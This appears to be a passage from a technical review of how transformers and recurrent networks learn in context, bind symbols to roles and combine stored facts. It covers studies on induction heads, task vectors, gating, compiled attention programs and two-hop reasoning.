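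Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning differently, by how much predictions improve later in a text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in all but their smaller models, so the apparent disagreement is mostly about what to call in-context learning.

Induction heads might still be necessary as a stage in training. They appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000, and many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help function-vector heads develop. Disabling induction heads in a finished network can't test this, because the network may have needed them only during training.

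Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore changed training so that it did not directly reward copying what had followed a token before. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the training error. In a transformer with a billion parameters, this excluded 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they excluded.

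They then gave both models 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers chose examples that never contained the right answer, the model with suppressed copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. On three tasks that involved whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so much of its apparent learning on those tasks had evidently been copying.

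Function-vector heads still formed in the model with suppressed copying, and its performance still depended on them. So a network doesn't need the usual sudden growth of induction heads before it can infer tasks. Induction heads could still play a smaller role, because one attention head in this model matched repeated tokens strongly, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. The main comparison also rests on one training run for each kind of model, and the scores are low (6.1% and 4.3% on word translation, for example).

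A different kind of copying may contribute to translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes heads that copy whole words as units of meaning rather than token by token. It found that these heads are responsible for word-level translation, where the prompt contains the answer's meaning but not the answer itself. With the ordinary induction heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Şahin and colleagues found that these word-level heads also developed in their model with suppressed copying.

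### Memorizing tasks or learning new ones

Large language models are trained on so many tasks that it's hard to tell whether they recognize a task or learn it from the prompt. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a setting where they knew every task. Each task is a Markov chain, a random process in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. They drew K chains at random, each with ten symbols, and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from them, so K measures the diversity of the training data.

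The transformer can estimate the next symbol from counts in the prompt, which also works for chains that were not in its training data, or it can identify which training chain produced the prompt and use the probabilities it memorized for that chain. Identification works with a shorter prompt but fails on new chains. Either strategy can use the frequencies of single symbols or of adjacent pairs, and the transformer went through phases that matched each of the four combinations.

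| | Uses single symbols | Uses adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from the prompt | Averages the symbols so far | Finds earlier copies of the current symbol and averages what followed them |
| Identifies a training chain | Averages the symbols and looks up the chain | Averages a code for each pair and looks up the chain |

Early in training, the network counted single symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains, it went on to memorize them. With more, it abruptly learned to count pairs, using an induction circuit. If training continued, a network trained on up to an estimated 7,000 chains would eventually switch to memorizing them, while one trained on more should keep counting pairs indefinitely.

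Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by blocking one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The circuit that identifies chains from pairs works as follows:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

The first layer turns each pair of neighboring symbols into a code λ. Attention in the second layer averages these codes into a task vector φ_n, and a feedforward block ψ combines that vector with the current symbol s_n to produce the prediction. To test this, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the network read a sequence from chain A. The network then made predictions according to chain B.

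They also found that the task vector encodes how probable each training chain is given the prompt, which is the quantity the Bayesian account depends on. At least in this small network, the Bayesian and function-vector accounts describe the same circuit. The Bayesian account describes what the circuit computes, and the function-vector account describes where the result is.

The threshold at 94 chains depends on whether the network learns to count pairs before it memorizes the chains. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, but learning to count pairs takes about the same time however many there are. When the researchers slowed down learning in the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper limit seems to depend on how many chains the last feedforward block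 can store and retrieve. Together these results help explain why transformers in the handwritten-character experiments learned to read labels from the prompt only when their training data was diverse enough.

A recurrent network could host the task-vector circuit, as Gibson and colleagues suggest, though they didn't train one. The vector is an average, and a network can update an average one pair at a time:

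φ_n = φ_{n−1} + (λ_n − φ_{n−1}) / n

They also found that this circuit can do more than memorize. In one experiment, they forced second-layer attention to weight all positions equally, so it couldn't match by content. The transformer could still learn to predict new chains if its internal vectors had about as many numbers as there are transition probabilities (100 for ten symbols). So in principle, a model can infer a new task of this kind without the selective look back that distinguishes attention from a fixed-size state.

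### Recurrent networks on the same problems

The accounts so far suggest that recurrent networks should be able to infer many rules from a prompt, and experiments confirm this. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained five architectures, including DSS, a state-space model, on prompts that each contained strings of bits labeled by an unknown rule. In one family of rules, conjunctions, a string is labeled 1 only if certain bits have certain values, for example if bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0. The network had to label a new string after seeing 69 to 139 examples, depending on the task.

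| Rule | LSTM (%) | DSS (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Any of three conjunctions | 95.5 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Weighted vote among the bits | 84.6 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| Whether the sum of two of ten bits is odd | 51.1 | 49.7 | 53.7 |
| Label of the most similar earlier string | 79.1 | 81.5 | 100.0 |

The LSTM matched or nearly matched the transformer on everything except the last rule. The conjunction result makes sense, because a learner can keep a list of the 56 possible conditions on 28 bits and cross out any that a string labeled 1 violates. That list fits in 56 bits of memory, however many examples the prompt contains. Finding the most similar earlier string requires access to individual examples, which recurrent networks generally have trouble with. But Bhattamishra and colleagues also report that the LSTM and DSS struggled to match the transformer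 on linear regression, where the examples can be summarized compactly, so needing individual examples can't be the only source of difficulty.

LSTMs and SSMs also differed from each other. On another family of rules, in which the label depends on whether a sum of bits passes a threshold, the LSTM scored 83.9%, close to the transformer's 85.3%, while DSS reached only 72.4%.

The odd-sum rule limits the gradient-descent account. An ordinary feedforward network learned the rule perfectly when the researchers trained it on the prompt's examples by gradient descent, but every architecture that had to learn the rule in context did no better than guessing. In-context learning in these networks therefore falls short of training a multilayer network on the prompt. The transformer could still use the rule, making no errors on later strings when the prompt began with examples chosen to identify the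 relevant bits unambiguously. The researchers report that most of their results with such examples also hold for the other architectures.

Networks with a fixed-size state can therefore use gradient steps, Bayesian weighting and task vectors, at least in principle, and LSTMs do infer rules from prompts. Since these mechanisms are available to both transformers and recurrent networks, they cannot by themselves explain why recurrent networks failed. A full explanation would also need a reason why recurrent networks use them less well or learn them less often.

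### A gate that favors memorizing

*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) offers such a reason for SSMs, using a task that a network can solve partly from memory. Each of P items has a usual label, but each label is flipped with small probability ε in any given prompt. The prompt lists several items with their current labels, and the network must then give the label of one of them. A network that memorizes the usual labels is right most of the time, but to be right every time it must use the labels in the prompt.

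Their model is a simplified Mamba layer whose state fades at a fixed rate as it reads. Let α be the fraction of an item's contribution that survives until the question. At the start of training, the tendency to read the prompt grows faster than the tendency to memorize by the factor

P α² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²)

With 100 items and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 28 if 90% of the contribution survives, but only 0.28 if 5% survives. In the second case, the network first learns to memorize. Tong and colleagues use a simplified description of training to show that it eventually learns to read the prompt, but only after a time roughly proportional to 1/α. Since α shrinks exponentially with distance, that time can be very long when the relevant item is far back.

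Trained Mamba models behaved as predicted. In one experiment, each prompt contained up to 512 key-value pairs, with eight tokens in each key and each value. Every value token had a 10% chance of being altered, so a network that had memorized the usual values would get a whole value right 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Models that started training with a slowly fading state reached perfect accuracy. Those that started with the fastest-fading state stayed near 43% throughout training, even though they had the same architecture, which could hold the answers.

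A more realistic test used 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba models that had to choose a software function from a list in the prompt. Slowing the fading before fine-tuning moderately improved their accuracy, and they less often invented functions that weren't on the list. Slow fading is a disadvantage in other settings, because irrelevant items accumulate in the state. On the artificial tasks, models with faster fading did better on prompts longer than those in training if the relevant item was near the end.

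The same problem could have affected LSTMs, whose forget gate also determines how fast a memory fades. If that gate starts near 0.5, only about 0.1% of a memory remains after ten steps, compared with about 90% at 0.99. This would fit the finding that LSTMs usually memorized the labels of handwritten characters but occasionally learned to read them from the prompt. But Tong and colleagues didn't test LSTMs, and their tasks require finding information in the prompt, not inferring a new rule from it.

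The idea is easy to test by training LSTMs of the same size on the same data and varying only the initial values of their forget gates. If starting the gates near 1 made most runs learn to infer a task from examples in the prompt, the earlier failures would have had more to do with initialization than with the lack of attention.

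## Assigning symbols to roles and recombining them

A network that has inferred a rule from examples still has to apply it to other symbols. Suppose a prompt shows that "A S D" means "pink red", where A is red and D is pink. The network has to infer that S reverses the order, then apply that reversal to whatever symbols are on either side of S in the question. This requires binding, or keeping track of which symbol fills which role. Compositional generalization depends on binding because familiar symbols appear in new roles. In-context learning also depends on it whenever the roles are assigned only in the prompt.

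Researchers have traced the complete circuit that binds symbols to roles in one small transformer, and have found simpler binding signals in large language models. But they have also found words bound to roles inside a recurrent network, and small transformers trained in the ordinary way recombined symbols poorly. Binding is therefore a better explanation of how transformers succeed than of why recurrent networks failed.

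### Why adding vectors is not enough

Suppose a network represents John as (1, 2) and the girl as (3, 1). If it simply adds the two, it gets (4, 3) both for "John loves the girl" and for "the girl loves John". Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy in the 1980s, the tensor product representation, which multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding:

T = Σ rᵢᵀ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is a word (the filler) and rᵢ is its role. With role vectors (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the person loved, "John loves the girl" becomes a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The reversed sentence has the same rows in the opposite order, so the two sentences now have different matrices.

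The roles don't need separate rows. With the role vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the rows for "John loves the girl" are (3, 2) and (−1, 1), and every number depends on both words. Multiplying the first row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding them, recovers the lover, (1, 2), which is John. A network could therefore contain an orderly set of roles even if no single unit corresponds to any of them. This matters for recurrent networks, whose states rarely have visible structure.

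### A circuit that matches places

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces how a small transformer solves problems like the one with S. The model has a two-layer encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a two-layer decoder, with eight attention heads in each layer. After 50 passes through 10,000 training episodes, the network answered 98% of 2,000 held-out episodes correctly.

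Each episode begins with a question, followed by the colors of some symbols and worked examples of some functions. A short one might contain the following:

- Question: B S A
- Colors: A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- Function: A S D = pink red

The right answer is "red blue". Each episode assigns colors and functions at random, so the network cannot store in its weights that A is red.

One part of the circuit labels colors with positions in the question. In the first encoder layer, a head attends from each A in the rest of the prompt to the A in the question and copies its position, third. In the second layer, another head attends from "red" to the A it is paired with and copies that label, so "red" is now labeled "third". "Blue" gets the label "first" from B in the same way.

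Another part labels each color in the worked example with a place in the rule. For each color on the right of "A S D = pink red", one head in the second encoder layer attends from the color to its own symbol on the left, and another attends from the color to S. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network compares the positions of these two symbols. D comes just after S, so it is third in the rule, and A comes just before S, so it is first.

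The decoder then matches the two sets of labels. A scanning head attends to the first color in the worked example and copies its place in the rule. The output head uses that place as its query, attends to the color with the same place in the question, and outputs it. For the next token, the scanning head moves to the second color.

| Answer token | Color scanned in the example | Place of its symbol in "A S D" | Symbol at that place in "B S A" | Output |
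|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | pink | third (D) | A | red |
| Second | red | first (A) | B | blue |

The rule works for new symbols because the scanning head passes on a place rather than a color. "Third place" links D to A, much as a variable would, even though D is not in the question and pink is not in the answer.

### What the interventions confirm

Tang and colleagues worked backward from the output head. For the first three tokens of an answer, this head more than 90% of the time attended most strongly to the color the network wrote next. For later tokens, two similar heads did part of this work. To find out which encoder heads supplied the labels, the researchers replaced the contributions of other heads with their averages and measured how well the output head still attended to the right color.

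They also removed the heads that pass labels along. Removing the head that copies places from the question, together with a similar head, made those places disappear from the next head's output. The two heads that read the worked example were enough to supply places in the rule, and removing either one disrupted this information.

The most specific test swapped the positions of A and B in the first head's values and left the output head's queries unchanged. If the circuit works as described, "red" should now carry the label "first" and "blue" the label "third", so the output head should attend to blue instead of red. The output head's attention did shift to blue. However, the researchers did not show that the swap completely changed the written answer, because other heads that the swap did not affect do similar work.

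This is strong evidence for a mechanism, but the task is narrower than "compositional generalization" suggests. The held-out episodes contained new combinations of assignments, but all nine symbols and six colors had appeared in training. A function of two symbols produces at most five colors, so only 62 patterns are possible (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). With two to four functions in each of 10,000 episodes, training almost certainly covered all of them. Each question also applies only one function, so the circuit explains how a rule transfers to new arguments but not how a network combines several rules.

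As with SCAN, limited memory would not prevent an LSTM from doing this task, because even the largest episode takes only about 70 bits to record. An LSTM would still have to learn the matching, and Tang and colleagues didn't train one.

### A program compiled into attention

Smolensky and colleagues approached binding by writing a symbolic program and translating it into the weights of a modified transformer. In their main example, the program is given a string and a version of it with two parts exchanged, and must make the same change to a new string. The parts can have different lengths, so the program must find where each one begins and ends.

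| Part of the prompt | Symbols | Slot of each symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Example, before | B C V D E | 1 1 V 2 2 |
| Example, after | D E V B C | 2 2 V 1 1 |
| New string | F G V J K L | 1 1 V 2 2 2 |
| Answer to write | J K L V F G | 2 2 2 V 1 1 |

The program is a list of production rules, each with a condition and an action. Every position in the prompt has a set of variables, such as its symbol, its slot and the part of the prompt it belongs to. A production changes the variables at one position when another position meets the production's condition. The first productions determine the slots. For instance, they treat V as a fixed marker because it occurs in both the example and the new string.

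Other productions write the answer. After J, the program finds J in the new string and copies the K that follows it, which is what an induction head does. After L, slot 2 is finished, so the program has to find out which slot comes next. In simplified form, the production for this is:

- Condition: position n begins a new slot in the example's answer, and the slot before it is the current one.
- Action: make the slot at n the next slot.

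In the example's answer, V follows slot 2, so the program writes V. Slot 1 follows V, so it then goes to slot 1 of the new string and writes F. This step also resembles induction, but it matches roles instead of tokens, which an ordinary induction head matches.

A compiler turns the productions into instructions for what Smolensky and colleagues call a QKV machine, a symbolic version of attention. The query lists the values that the condition requires, the key lists the values a position has, and the returned value carries out the action. A second compiler turns these instructions into numerical weights. The match score is

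score = (q · k) / ‖q‖²

If a query specifies two variables, a key scores 1 if it matches both and 0.5 if it matches only one. The network accepts only a score of 1, and normally selects the first position that has it.

The compiled network was right on all the first 1,000 examples in each of four test sets, including ones with unfamiliar symbols, longer slots and more slots. The researchers also prove that their programming language can compute anything a Turing machine can. In the proof, each position serves as one cell of the machine's tape, and five productions carry out each instruction. In another version, the prompt contains the machine's instructions, and a single repeated block of five layers can run any of them.

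These results depend on changes to the transformer. Besides replacing the softmax with exact matching, the design repeats some groups of layers until nothing changes and passes the whole internal state of one answer position to the next. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and passes on only the chosen token. Smolensky and colleagues themselves describe passing on the internal state as recurrence, so the construction can't show that a standard transformer has an advantage over recurrent networks.

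It also does not reveal how trained models learn in context. Smolensky and colleagues write that they "have no concrete answers" to that question, but they do offer predictions, for example that some head in a trained model should attend in the pattern that a given production requires. Their main program covers 11 of the 13 properties they regard as fundamental to symbolic computation. They report only preliminary work on the other two, recursion and the combination of several templates.

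### Binding in large language models

Large language models have to bind when a prompt describes several things at once. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts such as one that mentions a green square and a blue circle. They found that models attach a vector they call a binding ID to each item and its attribute. Roughly,

activation for "green" ≈ content of "green" + ID₁
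activation for "square" ≈ content of "square" + ID₁

while "blue" and "circle" share ID₂. To answer a question about the square, the model can look for the color with the same ID. Causal interventions supported this account, and the mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The IDs also lie in a continuous space, where the distance between two of them reflects how well the model can tell them apart.

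The IDs serve the same function as the place labels in the small network, and Smolensky and colleagues compare them to the labels their own program assigns to parts of the prompt. In 2025, Yang, Webb and colleagues reported a closer parallel in large models, where heads turn symbols into abstract variables, continue a pattern over those variables and then retrieve the matching symbol.

Later work suggests that models use more than one kind of label. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested 9 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 10 binding tasks, and argues that models don't retrieve bound items purely by their position in the list. Position worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. There the models relied more on two more precise signals, a lexical one based on the word to which the answer is bound and a reflexive one that points directly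 to the answer. The lexical signal seems much like associative recall, so part of what looks like abstract role assignment in large models may be looking up a word's partner.

Unreliable binding of items in the middle may also help explain why large models struggled with Smolensky and colleagues' templates. In tests from September and October 2024, GPT-4 did best of 12 models, completing 75 of 100 prompts made of random two-letter symbols. It managed 97% with two slots of one symbol each, but only 23% with ten slots. Making each slot ten symbols long did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 89%. Accuracy also depended on the type of symbol, rising to 88% with English words and falling to 54% with upper-case letter pairs. A system that manipulated pure symbols would be equally accurate with all of them. These models are now old, so the scores show only how binding failed in that generation.

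Roles can also be nested, as phrases are in a sentence. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar that repeatedly expands one symbol into several. If each symbol expands into two, three rounds produce a sequence of eight tokens, and the network predicts the last from the other seven. The transformers needed substantially more examples in the prompt for new combinations of known rules than for familiar kinds of sequence.

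Liu measured specialization, meaning how much each layer's attention varied with a token's place in the grammatical tree. In causal transformers, which attend only to earlier tokens, specialization was concentrated in the first two layers. In bidirectional transformers, it was strongest in the last layer. Liu suggests that specialization may be necessary for recombination, but the evidence is an inconsistent correlation. In the causal models, average specialization fell from about 0.6 to 0.5 while performance on new combinations improved, which Liu attributes to the work becoming concentrated in fewer layers. Liu also treats equal specialization scores of 0.51 as equal performance, although the score measures attention, not correct answers. An LSTM without attention has no such score, so we can't use this finding to determine what LSTMs lacked.

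### Roles inside a recurrent network

Smolensky and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Soulos and colleagues, which found that a recurrent encoder-decoder trained on SCAN did bind words to roles. Soulos and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the encoder's state as a sum of words multiplied by roles, without specifying the roles in advance, and the reconstruction was accurate. This is evidence against explaining recurrent networks' failures by an inability to bind words to roles.

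They then tested whether the roles affected the network's behavior. For the command "jump twice after run left", they subtracted the contribution of "twice" from the encoder's state and added what "thrice" would have contributed in the same role. The decoder produced the correct actions for "jump thrice after run left". Several such changes in a row turned the command into "walk thrice after look right", and the decoder still produced the correct actions.

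This is the same kind of causal evidence that supports binding in transformers. It shows that a recurrent network trained in the ordinary way can represent a command as parts in roles, and that its decoder can use those parts separately. But the network had already answered the original command correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what goes wrong with a verb that appears only on its own in training. Such a network might have a role for verbs but not represent "jump" as something that can fill it. That would fit Lake and Baroni's 2018 finding that their network's state for "jump" resembled no other command's state.

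### Architecture, memory or training

In ordinary SCAN training, "jump" always means the same action, so a network can store that meaning in its weights and never has to treat "jump" as one verb among several. Meta-learning removes this shortcut by training a network on many small problems, called episodes, so that it learns to solve new ones. Each episode changes what the words mean and gives the current meanings in the prompt, so memorizing them no longer helps. Over many episodes, each word can also appear in every role. This kind of training does not require a transformer.

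In 2023, Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train a transformer that they presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Tang and colleagues describe this transformer as having fewer than a million parameters. Lake had already used meta-learning in 2019 with a recurrent network that had an external memory, and that network solved several of the SCAN tests. Transformers trained in the ordinary way had mostly failed those tests. The transformer architecture was therefore not sufficient for success, and the 2019 result suggests it was not necessary either.

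The comparison leaves the role of memory open. The 2019 network had more than a fixed-size state because it could search an external memory for matching entries, which does much the same job as attention. The two studies also used different tasks. To separate the effects of training and memory, someone would have to train, on the same episodes, a transformer and a recurrent network of equal size without external memory, and tune both carefully. No such experiment seems to have been published on either Lake and Baroni's task or the one Tang and colleagues used.

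Smolensky and colleagues come closest. They trained several architectures on about 280,000 prompts, each with a randomly generated template, so the networks had to read the template from the prompt. The training templates had one, two or four slots, and each slot held one, two or four symbols. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New symbols | Slots of 7 symbols | 7 slots |
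|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (encoder-decoder) | 98.4 | 85.7 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 18.3 |
| Transformer (decoder only) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 69.1 | 22.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 70.0 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Mamba | 99.8 | 91.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Convolutional | 62.8 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Mamba did better than the encoder-decoder transformer on new prompts of the familiar kind, so a fixed-size state doesn't prevent a network from extracting a template and filling it with other symbols. The LSTM did worse despite having attention, but it scored only 70% on its training prompts and 64% on new ones, which suggests it had more trouble learning the task than transferring it.

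That difficulty could come from the training settings. All the networks used the same learning rate, and Smolensky and colleagues call these experiments exploratory. Few settings worked for the LSTMs of Lee and colleagues, so trying only one is a weak test. The networks also differed in depth, and Mamba and the decoder-only transformer processed twice as many prompts per training step as the LSTM. The fairest comparison is between the LSTM and the encoder-decoder transformer, which had the same depth, width and batch size, though not necessarily the same number of parameters.

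Transformers had a clear advantage when slots were longer than in training. Mamba had learned the task, so a failure to learn it can't explain the transformers' advantage over Mamba. That advantage may have more to do with copying longer strings than with assigning roles, since a longer slot adds symbols to copy but no roles. Adding roles was harder for the transformers too, and their accuracy fell to 18% and 22% with seven slots.

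Every trained network failed on the new symbols. These had appeared in training only in prompts to repeat a single symbol, much as "jump" had appeared only on its own in 2018. Despite training on hundreds of thousands of changing templates, even the transformers did not learn to treat such a symbol as a possible filler. The hand-compiled network got these prompts right, so an attention-based design can solve them, but ordinary training did not produce a network that could. In this respect, the trained transformers of 2024 failed in the same way as the recurrent networks of 2018.

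## Combining stored facts across layers

In the previous section, the network had to combine symbols and rules supplied in the prompt. A language model also has to combine facts stored in its weights. For example, it may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", which doesn't name Michelle, the network must identify her and look up her birth year before it produces the next word.

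Transformers can learn to combine stored facts, but they usually fail when one of the facts appeared only on its own in training, much as the networks of 2018 failed with "jump". Researchers have traced the failure to how a transformer distributes facts across its layers. Adding a form of recurrence largely fixes the problem, so this failure does little to explain why recurrent networks did worse.

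### Two lookups in one pass

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus many two-step questions that chain one fact to another. These questions used only 95% of the facts (the practiced facts) and never the other 5% (the isolated facts).

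After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions that combined practiced facts. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on the new questions became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. On questions made from isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

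Wang and colleagues found a two-stage circuit in the trained network. Applied to the example, it works as follows:

1. At the word "wife", the lower layers look up Barack's wife. By layer 5, the activation there represents Michelle, the bridge entity that links the two facts.
2. At the word "born", the lower layers mostly carry the relation forward unchanged.
3. The upper layers bring Michelle and "born" together, and look up 1964.

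The researchers read the intermediate activations with the logit lens, a method that applies the network's output step to them early. They also replaced the layer-5 activation at the first relation with one from a question with a different first relation, and counted how often the answer changed. This effect was very weak when the network had just fitted its training data, and it grew substantially during the delay. The bridge entity was readable in that activation all along, but the second lookup developed late.

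Their explanation for the delay is that the two-stage circuit has less to store. The network trained on 7.2 two-step questions for each practiced fact, or 273,600 in total. Memorizing everything would mean storing 313,600 items, whereas the circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. Training includes weight decay, a pressure toward smaller weights, which gradually favors the solution that stores less. As this account predicts, stronger weight decay shortened the delay. So did more two-step questions per fact. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the number of questions per fact fixed made no difference. A larger network needed fewer steps but otherwise made no difference.

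### Why a known fact can be unusable

The circuit needs some facts stored in both the lower and upper layers. When the input is just "Michelle born", the lower layers can look up 1964 immediately, so nothing in training requires the upper layers to store it. In the two-step question, though, the network identifies Michelle only around layer 5. By then the layers that store her birth year have already run, and a standard transformer cannot go back to them.

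*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* works out what this duplication costs. That 2025 paper compares memorizing every two-step answer with learning a single lookup and applying it twice. For N people and R relationships, the storage required is

memorizing: N R² log₂ N bits
one lookup, used twice: N R log₂ N bits

With 1,000 people and 10 relationships, memorizing the answer to every two-relationship question takes about 1 million bits, while storing the individual facts once takes about 100,000. A transformer that has to store the facts in both its lower and upper layers needs about 200,000 bits, which is still far less than memorizing every answer, but it has to learn the second copy separately.

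Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer to compare two entities, for example by age, which serves as a useful control for this explanation. Comparison also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers only compare the values. On this task the network did generalize to isolated facts, again after a delay. It can therefore use an isolated fact in a new question if it needs the fact only in the lower layers.

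If the explanation is right, an isolated fact should cause trouble only as the second fact in a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in nearly the same setting in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a four-way split of the questions from *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). Accuracy became perfect when both facts were practiced. It also improved when only the first fact was isolated, though later in training. Accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact was isolated.

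Zhang and colleagues attribute the success with an isolated first fact to how the network represents entities. Several facts can lead to Michelle, and early in training each produced a different activation. The researchers inserted one fact's activation into a two-step question that reached the same entity through another fact. Over training, the swap left the answer unchanged more and more often, first with activations from practiced facts and later with activations from isolated ones. Accuracy on the corresponding questions rose at the same times.

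For the second fact, Zhang and colleagues examined what the upper layers do with a fact on its own. From layer 5 onward, a simple linear formula predicted the final activation almost perfectly, which suggests that the upper layers only pass on an answer the lower layers have already found. In two-step questions, the formula fit much less well at layer 5 because the upper layers still had to combine the entity with the relation. They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, using the internal activations for an entity and a relation as input instead of the words. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, although the training included no two-step questions.

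That result also helps make sense of an earlier finding that seemed to count against the storage explanation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an attempt to force facts into the right order by fine-tuning earlier layers on the first facts and later layers on the second. The models still failed to combine them. So storing the second fact in the upper layers isn't enough. Those layers probably also have to learn to look it up from an internal activation, which training on single facts doesn't require.

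### Before and after the delay

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that the network establishes its reasoning path early and connects more facts to it during the delay. They dispute the idea, suggested by the word "grokking", that the network suddenly discovers how to reason. They used the same numbers of entities and facts, but a transformer that shares weights between layers. On questions about practiced facts, the logit lens showed the same path before and after the delay, with the bridge entity appearing in the middle layers.

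The stages they observed for isolated facts fit this description. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Some 200,000 steps later, it consistently produced the right bridge entity for questions about isolated facts, but its use of that entity to reach the answer stabilized only after a million steps. Sparse data caused this long delay, since the network needed only about 300,000 steps and ended up on the same path when He and colleagues added training questions that used each isolated fact in both positions.

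The logit lens shows that an activation contains the bridge entity, but not that the answer depends on it. Wang and colleagues also found the entity there before the delay, when changing the activation hardly affected the answer. So the path may look the same before and after the delay, even though the network relies on it much more afterward. The two studies also used different architectures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

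A delayed rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses the two-stage path either. In another experiment, He and colleagues added questions that used the isolated facts only in the second position. Accuracy rose after a delay as usual, but the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers, so the accuracy curve alone would have been misleading about what the network had learned.

They then taught their networks 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and two-step questions about the old ones. Networks with the two-stage path could immediately use a new fact for the first step of a question. When the second step needed a new fact, they found the right bridge entity but failed to answer the question. Networks without the path could recall the new facts but not combine them with old ones. So even after grokking, the networks did not have a general rule that they could apply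 to every fact they learned.

### Exposure in training

Invented symbols make it easy to control which facts a network has combined, but they are far from ordinary text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with biographies of 100,000 invented people, written in English. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. The pretraining data contained single facts about everyone, but it included two-step statements, such as one about the birthday of someone's friend, for only some of the people.

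A small GPT-2 model trained without any two-step statements correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group but about 1% of two-step ones. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding data about the first group. The table shows some results after fine-tuning on questions about other members of that group.

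| Added pretraining data | Two-step accuracy, first group (%) | Two-step accuracy, second group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts in a structured format | 1 | 1 |
| Two-step statements in English that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Two-step statements in English that don't | 54 | 1 |
| Both kinds, in English and structured form | 76 | 1 |

The statements that helped left out the bridge entity, as the questions did. Some of the 76% may be recall, because the two-step statements in pretraining were about the same people as the test questions. Three-step accuracy stayed at about 1% even for that group. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

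They conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining included such combinations. The people in the second group were friends and enemies only of one another, so both facts in every question were isolated, and we can't tell from their experiment which of the two lookups failed.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) found an exception to this conclusion. They trained a standard GPT-2-like network on a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' task, with 200 entities and 4,000 facts. Each fact appeared both in its usual form and with a meaningless placeholder token that moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-step question. The added examples contained no two-step answers. After a delay, the network correctly answered every two-step question about facts it had never seen combined. With ordinary training data,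 its accuracy on these questions stayed near zero.

Their further tests show which parts of this change mattered. The network failed on the isolated facts when only those facts appeared in the shifted form. It partly succeeded when all the practiced facts and only some of the isolated ones appeared in that form. Without any two-step questions in training, it could not even combine the practiced facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the network learns from the practiced facts how to use a fact in the shifted form, and can then use isolated facts the same way.

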